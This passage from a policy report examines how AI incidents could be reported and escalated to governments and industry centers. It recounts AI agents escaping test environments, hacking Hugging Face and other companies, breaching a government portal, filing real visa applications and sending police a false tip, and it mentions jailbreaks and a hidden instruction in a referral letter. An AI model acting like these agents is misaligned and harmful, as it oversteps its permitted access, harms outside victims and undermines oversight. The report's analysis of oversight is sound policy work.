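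Designation would bring practical benefits, such as help after an attack and current threat intelligence, often free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to be covered eventually, through a new sector or an existing one. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead, because Commerce and Treasury have taken prominent roles in AI policy.

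Designation alone would not give anyone the power to compel a lab. The president can designate a sector by memorandum, and a memorandum directs federal agencies. Shopping malls and stadiums belong to a designated sector, but that status does not let CISA inspect their computers. Electric utilities face binding standards, but those come from section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

Designation could bring labs under an existing law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Clark Hill's *CISA Regulations Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents and Critical Infrastructure Proceeding* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation expects designation to subject the AI sector to this duty. That would be the third grade of authority, but CISA would hold it,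 and an AI center would receive only what CISA passed on. The nonprofit wants Congress to have CISA audit data centers and develop enforceable security standards with AI companies.

### Who could settle a dispute between subgroups

Suppose the center learns that a single trick can get a popular model to give dangerous medical advice and to explain how to make a toxin. The hospitals' analyst wants to warn every hospital today, but the biological group wants to wait until the lab has a fix, because a warning might reveal the trick.

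In a private center, the board would have the last word. IT-ISAC says its board consists of its Gold-level members and meets quarterly. Quarterly meetings would be too slow for an urgent case. If an AI center also reserved its board for the members that paid most, the labs would be deciding disputes about their own products. It would be better to give hospitals and other users some of the seats, have the board agree on rules in advance, and have the center's director apply them within hours.

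The government's councils would not be much help. Within a sector, agencies can resolve their differences in a government coordinating council, according to CISA's *Government Coordinating Councils*. Disputes across sectors can go to the Federal Senior Leadership Council, which the Defense Department and CISA co-lead. The council works by consensus, according to CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council*, so one department could probably hold up a decision. CISA's director can choose who sits on the ANCHOR-CI councils but cannot use that power to tell a private center what to publish.

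Even if the hospitals won the argument, they would not see the details if the lab that filed the report had marked it red. A membership contract could let the center's director override that marking when lives are at risk. The labs would need to accept this clause before such a case arose, because the lab with the faulty model would have a strong reason to refuse it afterward.

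## Escalation from a first report to an order to act

A center's director could decide within hours who may read a lab's report, but could not make the lab switch off a faulty model. That order would have to come from someone with more power, so the center needs an escalation path, which is a set of agreed steps for passing a report to people who can act. Each step needs a trigger and a time limit.

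The escalation path has to sort reports by severity, or a failed hacking attempt will get the same attention as a model that can design a virus. The trigger for each level should be something junior staff can see for themselves, such as "an agent reached the internet without permission", rather than "a serious risk", which people can argue about. Deadlines should run from when staff first suspect the event, because running them from confirmation gives a lab a reason to confirm slowly.

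The rules should also name the person who receives the report, and a deputy for when that person is asleep. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, the leaders in charge of incident response at OpenAI had not heard about the agents' message board. Finally, the last person to receive the report must be able to order action, because otherwise each step only informs more people.

### What NERC's alerts oblige a utility to do

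NERC, which writes the power grid's binding standards, also sends utilities alerts about new dangers. NERC's *About Alerts* defines three levels.

| Level | Must the utility answer? | Must it do what the alert describes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Industry Advisory | No | No, the alert only gives information |
| 2. Recommendation to Industry | Yes | No |
| 3. Essential Action, which needs the approval of NERC's board | Yes | No |

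The recipients are clear. Each utility has a primary compliance contact, who must acknowledge a Level 2 or 3 alert and report back. Other contacts at the utility get a copy so that they can start work, and NERC generally sends every copy within an hour, according to NERC's *Who else will get this alert?*

The "No" in the bottom row means that recipients don't have to take an Essential Action, despite its name, and even an industry group has misreported this. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centers, including those that train AI models. Some large customers had been cutting their power use within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents community-owned utilities, reported that companies "must implement" the alert's seven actions. But the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation,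 Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), states that "it does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and that NERC will not penalize a utility for skipping them.

Utilities had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer its questions by August 3. One action it listed was to collect detailed data from each data center on how the center's equipment behaves when the voltage drops. A utility could reply that it already did this, that it planned to, or "No, and we have no plans to modify our requirements". If it said no, it had to explain why. A utility that breaks one of NERC's binding standards can still be fined, but the fine is for breaking the standard, not for how it responds to the alert.

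The answers are useful even though nobody has to act on an alert. NERC had sent an earlier Level 2 alert on the same subject and learned from the replies that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. It then moved up to Level 3. NERC is also drafting rules that would register data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and it has proposed a new standard for them. A utility that declines to act on an alert may therefore help bring about a mandatory standard.

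This kind of escalation is slow. In 2023 so few owners of solar plants answered a Level 2 alert in time that NERC gave them another month, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023). In an emergency, the grid relies instead on regional control centers called reliability coordinators, which watch it around the clock. Under NERC's standards, a utility must obey their operating instructions, such as an order to cut customers' power, unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

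An AI center could copy the duty to answer without a new law. Its membership contract could require each lab to reply to a serious warning within a week, stating whether it had tested its models and what it had changed. A lab could still reply that it had done nothing, but the center would know which labs had not acted and could tell the other members how many.

### CISA's emergency directives

A federal agency that receives an emergency directive from CISA must answer it and carry it out. CISA's power to issue these directives comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and covers civilian agencies' computers, but not those of the military or intelligence agencies.

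On December 13, 2020, CISA learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. That night it ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to report by noon the next day. Thousands of private companies had installed the same updates. CISA could urge them to disconnect Orion too, but they were legally free to leave it running.

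A directive can still hurt a private company that sells to the government. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, which lost those customers. CISA could presumably order agencies to disconnect from a lab's model if the model threatened their systems. The lab would lose some business and its reputation would suffer considerably, but it could keep serving its other customers.

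### The 2024 scheme for dangerous capabilities

NERC and CISA mostly deal with known kinds of equipment. A lab may discover that its model can do something nobody has planned for. In June 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed a path for such discoveries, which they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability is an ability that could do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The scheme drew on interviews with 66 experts and would work like this:

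1. **Someone finds the capability.** The finder might be the lab's own testers, an outside evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. **The finder reports it.** The report goes to the lab and to a single coordinating office, preferably inside the US government. An outside researcher could go straight to the office if the lab failed to pass the finding on.
3. **The coordinator sorts the report.** It sends the report to a working group for that hazard, each with a lead agency. The suggested leads were the health department for biological weapons and CISA for cyberattacks. The coordinator would keep reports of models acting on their own, because no existing agency clearly handles them.
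4. **The working group checks the claim and organizes a response.** The lab might restrict access to the model, a cloud company might refuse to host it, or companies that make DNA might screen their orders differently.
5. **The gravest cases go to the president and the National Security Council.** The proposal gives threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths as an example.

The scheme names recipients, but some other parts are unfinished. It calls for reporting deadlines but sets none. For severity, it suggests adapting a CISA system for software flaws, whose highest category is "Act". The proposal includes the caveat that this leaves room for disagreement, since one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

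The power to act is the weakest part of the proposed escalation process. In one of the proposal's examples, researchers find that an AI tool can design viable new viruses, and a military laboratory confirms it. Agencies then "may request" that the developer restrict access. The proposal also says that governments could compel a developer to improve its security, but it doesn't identify a law that would let them.

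### Would a general AI center be too slow?

The proposal gives two reasons for choosing its coordinator over the AI center that senators had suggested a month earlier. A center that monitored every kind of AI risk might receive so many reports that an urgent one could wait in a long queue. Such centers are also usually private, which makes them a poor place to keep information about weapons. The coordinator would take only the most dangerous findings, about 100 to 1,000 reports a year, with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million.

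A long queue is a reasonable worry but not a decisive objection. The proposal suggests giving known experts an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front, and a general center could do the same. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a private center would need staff with security clearances and secure rooms before it could discuss what a hostile state is trying to build, and some of its members would never be allowed in.

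Congress has not created the coordinator. The scheme also relied on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some parts of the scheme exist in voluntary form, including the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the model testing under Trump's June 2026 order. But that testing and Gold Eagle are both about cybersecurity, so neither is an obvious place to report a model that could design a biological virus.

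### Hersman's AI threat fusion center

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, addressed the problem of secret information in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). She called for an AI threat fusion center. A fusion center brings together analysts from different organizations to combine what they know, including classified intelligence.

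Hersman worries most about biological attacks. Companies and agencies already have ways to exchange unclassified warnings about cyberattacks, which are common, but not about biological attacks, which are rare. Suppose a lab finds that its model is good at one difficult step in growing a virus. The lab can't tell whether that step has been holding back a hostile state's weapons program. An intelligence agency might know, but it wouldn't know what the model can do, so neither can judge the danger alone.

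Hersman also describes an episode she calls a "pickup game", in which the government and a lab had no agreed process and made up the rules as they went along. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was only a narrow jailbreak. The company restored access on June 30, after the two sides reached an agreement.

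The government probably used export controls, since Hersman links to a Reuters report about it lifting those controls on Fable. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A lab that can't check every user's nationality may then have to switch a model off for everyone.

The episode shows that the government can already exercise the fifth grade of authority, the power to order action, over a frontier lab in some circumstances. But in June, nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could step in, or who would settle a disagreement about the facts. A fusion center could help establish the facts, but sharing intelligence would not determine who can give the order.

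There is no sign that the government has opened a fusion center for AI. The AI task force comes closest, because its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence and oversees the agencies whose secrets Hersman wants shared with labs. The administration decides whether he shares them.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The task force soon had a real case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, the companies say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

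The news then spread in stages:

- **Before the public warning:** The government, the labs or both told a few others. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, though it hasn't said when.
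- **December 2:** The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including both labs, urged everyone to switch. The NSA also joined CISA and the White House's cyber office in saying that the danger was not "immediate and widespread".
- **December 3:** Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use.
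- **December 5:** Anthropic and OpenAI publicly identified themselves as the finders.

The British response was calmer than the American one. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, but he stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

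A bank's security team would have had a confusing week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a different, theoretical attack on the newer standards. On Wednesday, the NSA told people to move quickly to those standards because of something it would not describe. The same day, officials said there was no immediate threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

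The mathematics should not have gone to an AI center, because every extra reader made a leak more likely. But the AI center could have sent the banks' center a short note on Wednesday explaining that Monday's attack was separate, that the new weaknesses did not affect the replacement standards, and that banks should keep switching to them. The labs did not tell the public most of this plainly until Saturday.

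#### What officials did, and what the labs chose to do

The December 2 announcements contained advice but no new order to a private company. The NSA wrote that it "advises" operators of even the government's own sensitive networks to move faster, although a 2022 presidential memorandum had given its director the power to issue binding directives for those networks. The operators already faced a January 1 deadline under the NSA's existing encryption rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

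Much of the rest depended on the labs' goodwill. Their joint statement doesn't mention any law that required them to report. They decided to restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models and add safeguards against users who want help breaking encryption. They also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. When Clayton's December 5 statement said that labs must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", it was citing a voluntary agreement.

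The government may want more control next time. On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require AI researchers to have security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work and let the agency see significant findings first. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays Reuters' account that Anthropic paused such research in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI also paused, all at the NSA's request. Two days after Reuters' report, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Even if Reuters is right, the labs agreed to a request that another lab could have refused.

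Companies and independent experts say controls on research would harm national security, according to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. The labs argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a good argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one against a duty to report, because a lab can tell the government what it has found and keep working.

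Giving the NSA the first look raises a different problem, because the agency protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, and it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. A reporting rule should therefore name a second recipient whose only job is defense, such as CISA. In December the labs could speak up if they thought the government was waiting too long, but a rule that put the NSA in charge of disclosure might take that option away.

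### A worked path for a frontier lab

The table below is illustrative, and no lab or agency has adopted it. The first four business days come from the draft rules of SAFE, the proposed exchange for reports about AI agents, and the other time limits are invented. The last column lists federal officials who could order the lab itself to act within days, without first going to court.

| Level and trigger | Clock, from first suspicion | Recipient | Who can order the lab to act today |
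|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | Four business days | The center's analysts | **Nobody** |
| **2.** An agent gets out but does no known harm | 24 hours | The center's director, who warns other labs | **Nobody** |
| **3.** The lab's agents break into another organization's computers | One hour | The victim, the FBI and CISA | **Nobody.** CISA can only order civilian agencies to protect their own systems |
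| **4.** A test or jailbreak shows that a model could help build a biological weapon or break widely used encryption | Same day, before anyone else gets access | The AI task force and the agency that knows the hazard | **The Commerce Department, in part,** through export controls |
| **5.** A model is causing serious harm and the lab cannot stop it | Fifteen minutes | The president's national security staff | **Nobody with a power designed for this.** The president could try general emergency laws |

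The gaps at the first two levels are the easiest to fill, because labs could fill them by contract. Labs could agree that the center's director may pause a test for 48 hours after an agent escapes. They could also agree to give 60 days' notice before leaving the center, so that a lab couldn't resign to avoid the pause. This would still be only the second grade of authority, and a lab that ignored the director would face expulsion or a lawsuit. But a two-day pause is minor compared with the harm an escaped agent might do, so a lab might well accept it in advance.

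Level 3 is more worrying. If Hugging Face had worked out on July 16 whose agents had broken in, it could have called OpenAI and the FBI, but no federal official already had the power to make OpenAI stop the test that day. A court could order a company to stop, but only after the victim or the government had gathered evidence and persuaded a judge, and the agents would keep working in the meantime.

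Export controls are poorly suited to Level 4. They are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so they give the government strong control over a model the public can use but much less over one that a lab's American staff use internally. The encryption weaknesses came from unreleased models. The dispute over Mythos also shows why the trigger needs careful wording, because Anthropic considered the flaw narrow but the government treated it as an emergency.

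At Level 5, fifteen minutes is too short for almost any legal process. If the lab has lost control of the model, an order to the lab may not help either. The cloud company that runs the computers could cut their power, so its duty engineer should be on the list of recipients and have the lab's advance permission to do so.

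## Who must report AI incidents today, and to whom

An escalation path cannot begin until somebody files a report. Requiring that report takes the third grade of authority, the lowest binding grade. California and the European Union can already require frontier labs to report incidents, and New York and Illinois will be able to from the start of 2027. No AI center has this power, and the laws are a poor match for the incidents that labs had in 2026.

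### What California counts as an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, which only the largest training runs reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

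The law covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

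These conditions exclude many incidents. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report it under the first item until someone was hurt.

California officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* said the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify either. Nobody died, no public account puts the damage near a billion dollars, and it would be hard to show that agents practicing their hacking were deceiving OpenAI in the way the last item describes. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout so far has clearly qualified.

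New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That definition might well have included the Hugging Face intrusion. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's. Reports in New York will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

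### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab could treat California's maximum fine as a minor expense, but under the EU rules a lab with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

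A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report without "undue delay". A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still report under the Act, but what counts as undue delay is open to dispute between the company and the AI Office.

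OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which fell below California's reporting threshold. It's unclear whether the EU's AI Act required this, because the Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. As Fischer and Presta describe, the AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident, which made it an early test of Europe's threshold.

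European law would still do little to help other labs. GovAI points out that the law does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### A federal law without a rule

CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on cyber incident reporting, does not yet require any company to report, because the duty starts only when CISA finishes the rule that defines who must report what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, which is still not in force. Once the rule is in force, CISA can demand information from a company that fails to report, issue a subpoena and then ask the Justice Department to go to court.

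Even a finished rule would fit AI badly. AI has no sector of its own, although some labs might fall under information technology. The duty to report also falls on the organization that is attacked. If a lab's agents broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report what it saw, but the lab, which has the agents' records, would not have to report anything.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) | CIRCIA (US) |
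|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a report** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Serious incidents, defined by the harm | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | CISA |
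| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Subpoena, then court |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | Starts in 2027 | In force, with fines | Waiting for the final rule |

### How a center could get copies

None of these laws requires reports to go to an ISAC. California lets its officials share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list private centers as recipients. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will also publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first summary could be very short if no breakout has met the reporting threshold.

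The easiest change, which needs no legislation, would be for an AI center's contract to require members to send it a copy of whatever they file with a government, except anything too dangerous to circulate. That would still be only the second grade of authority, but it would add little work because the labs would already have written the reports.

Legislators could name the center as a recipient of incident reports, as the grid's cybersecurity standard does with the E-ISAC. A milder option is to follow CIRCIA, which lets a company file through a third party, including an information sharing organization. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab could send one report to the center, which would forward it to every government that requires one. Labs would probably like this, because they might otherwise have to report a single incident separately to California, New York and the European Union.

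Neither change would help much while the definitions are so narrow. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Current rules require almost none of these reports.

### What six companies promised the White House

The federal government has relied on promises instead. The White House accord of September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies made four commitments, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*:

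1. to adopt controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends
2. to give staff enough power to stop models from hacking
3. to submit to outside evaluation
4. to have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress

None of the four promises, as Duball summarizes them, is to report incidents. The White House also announced no way to enforce them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

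On December 3, the companies and the AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

The sequence is odd because the auditor could start a month before the company has any standards to audit against. The auditor also has no deadline to finish. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Each company sets its own standards, so a lab could meet every deadline by hiring a good auditor to check it against weak rules.

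Dates make the accord easier to test. Anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name in January, whereas nobody could have said in October that a company without an auditor was breaking the accord.

### The task force and its warning system

Trump announced the AI task force on October 4. Its vice chairs, under Jay Clayton, are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.

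The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

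Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Michael's system is the closest federal equivalent to the part of an AI center that would receive incident reports. But a center also has to send out warnings. If a system told only officials about a jailbreak, the other labs and the hospitals that use their models would be as exposed as before.

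### Anthropic's disclosure in October

The task force's first case came before it had a charter. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a test model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

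Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected both problems in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the police at about the same time, then published a report on October 9.

That day the task force's leaders responded with a statement to all AI companies, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", and that the process was "not optional". The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

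It also cited no law, so formally this is still the first grade of authority. Labs have practical reasons to obey anyway, since the administration forced Anthropic to take down two models in June and might find a way to do something similar again.

#### Would a deadline have helped?

The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done, and the company then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police. Under a 72-hour rule that ran from discovery, the police would have heard only days sooner.

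To shorten the rest, somebody would have to make labs watch their agents more closely, for example by checking every outside website a model reaches during a test. Setting that kind of standard for how labs work takes the fourth grade of authority. A power to compel reports is worth less if companies don't know what they have to report.

OpenAI's conduct in Australia is a better argument for deadlines. After the company discovered that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta describe both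 cases. Both companies chose when to release what they knew, and a legal deadline would take that choice away, provided the law covered the event.

Voluntary reporting deserves some credit. Anthropic looked for these incidents, found them and disclosed them, and outsiders might never have connected 20 incomplete visa applications with an AI test. The disclosure drew a public rebuke that described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A rival reading that statement could decide to report its own incidents faster or to look less hard for them.

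### Too many federal recipients

On October 16, the NSA, CISA and the AI testing office at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It gives better instructions than the task force's and lists ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to "Notify Government".

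The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications fit this definition, as would many of the escapes that California's law doesn't cover. The guidance also covers near misses and gives companies channels for sharing them with all three agencies, according to Hoefer.

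The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so a jailbreak would have to be reported through ordinary cybersecurity channels. The hospital whose model followed a hidden instruction in a referral letter might struggle to tell which kind of incident it had. The practices are also voluntary, so a lab can adopt the definition without reporting anything.

A lab that wanted to comply in November could have written to NIST, the NSA, CISA or the task force, and Michael's system was still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the subjects for future work.

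#### Why CISA's absence matters

CISA helped write the October guidance, so the administration hasn't shut it out completely. But it has no seat on the task force, whose job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Trump's announcement, quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA's advisers around the country already work with hospitals and water utilities. Michael will need those contacts if he learns on a Friday night that a model can break into a common type of water pump controller.

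A lab that sent its reports straight to a Pentagon official instead of CISA might also lose legal protection. The 2015 sharing law generally protects a company that gives threat information to the federal government only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. The president can add another agency's channel, but not one run by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Congress wanted a civilian agency to receive this information because of worries about military surveillance.

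The administration could fix this by having CISA receive the reports and pass them to Michael within minutes. That would also avoid building a second system for companies that will one day have to report to CISA under the 2022 law.

#### The Commerce Department's testing office

The Action Plan called for NIST's testing office to help set up the AI center, but the office has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The administration has renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that its officials recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

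Three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the office six months earlier.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being close to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could happen, but the critics' fear is more credible now that the office has stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered unpublished findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped.

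An AI center's technical independence matters most when a lab disputes a report. A technical office with its own reputation could test the model and say who was right. But if its staff answer to the people negotiating the accord with that lab, both the lab and its critics will have reason to doubt the result.

### How pilots report their mistakes

In aviation, one body receives reports of mistakes and a different body punishes them. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

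The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but no harm results. She sends NASA a report within ten days. Analysts there read it, call her if they need more detail, remove her name, and send back a slip that proves she filed. If the FAA learns of the error from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she shows the slip. The waiver applies only if the mistake was unintentional and she had no recent violations, and it does not cover crimes or accidents. FAA rules also forbid using the report against her, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

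Part of this would suit engineers at AI labs. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in May could have sent a neutral body a one-paragraph description. But there are so few frontier labs that removing names would hide much less than it does for pilots.

#### Does it work for companies?

Unlike a pilot, a company can weigh a fine against the profit from continuing a violation. The FAA has a separate program for airlines. An airline that finds its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately, and fixes the problem in a way the FAA accepts. This is a better model for AI labs than the pilots' program because the company has to fix the problem to avoid the penalty.

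A disclosure program can go badly wrong if the regulator is too friendly. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then kept flying them for several days, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. GovAI proposes pairing trials of safe harbors with independent investigations of serious incidents and follow-up checks on repairs, which might catch a case like Southwest's.

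The administration may be moving in this direction. In November, the task force advised agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog. The post relies on one unnamed official, so it needs better confirmation. If the post is right, the task force made this offer about five weeks after its October threat, and in place of it.

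The offer would help a lab less than the FAA's helps a pilot. A pilot who reports may save her license, but a lab has no federal license to lose, and no federal regulator has a standard fine for letting an agent escape. Until Congress creates some penalties, agencies have little to waive. Labs are more afraid that a candid report will be used in a lawsuit, and the task force can't waive someone else's lawsuit.

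## Antitrust and liability law

Labs that share reports through a center could face two kinds of lawsuit. Customers or the government could accuse them of using the center to avoid competing with one another. Someone harmed by a model could also sue the lab, obtain its report and use it as evidence. In 2015 Congress partly protected companies from both risks, but it wrote the law to address hacking, and many AI reports don't involve hacking.

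### Sharing a fact, a safeguard or a delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, and good intentions are no defense. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A customer who wins a lawsuit can collect three times the loss, so companies fear even a weak case.

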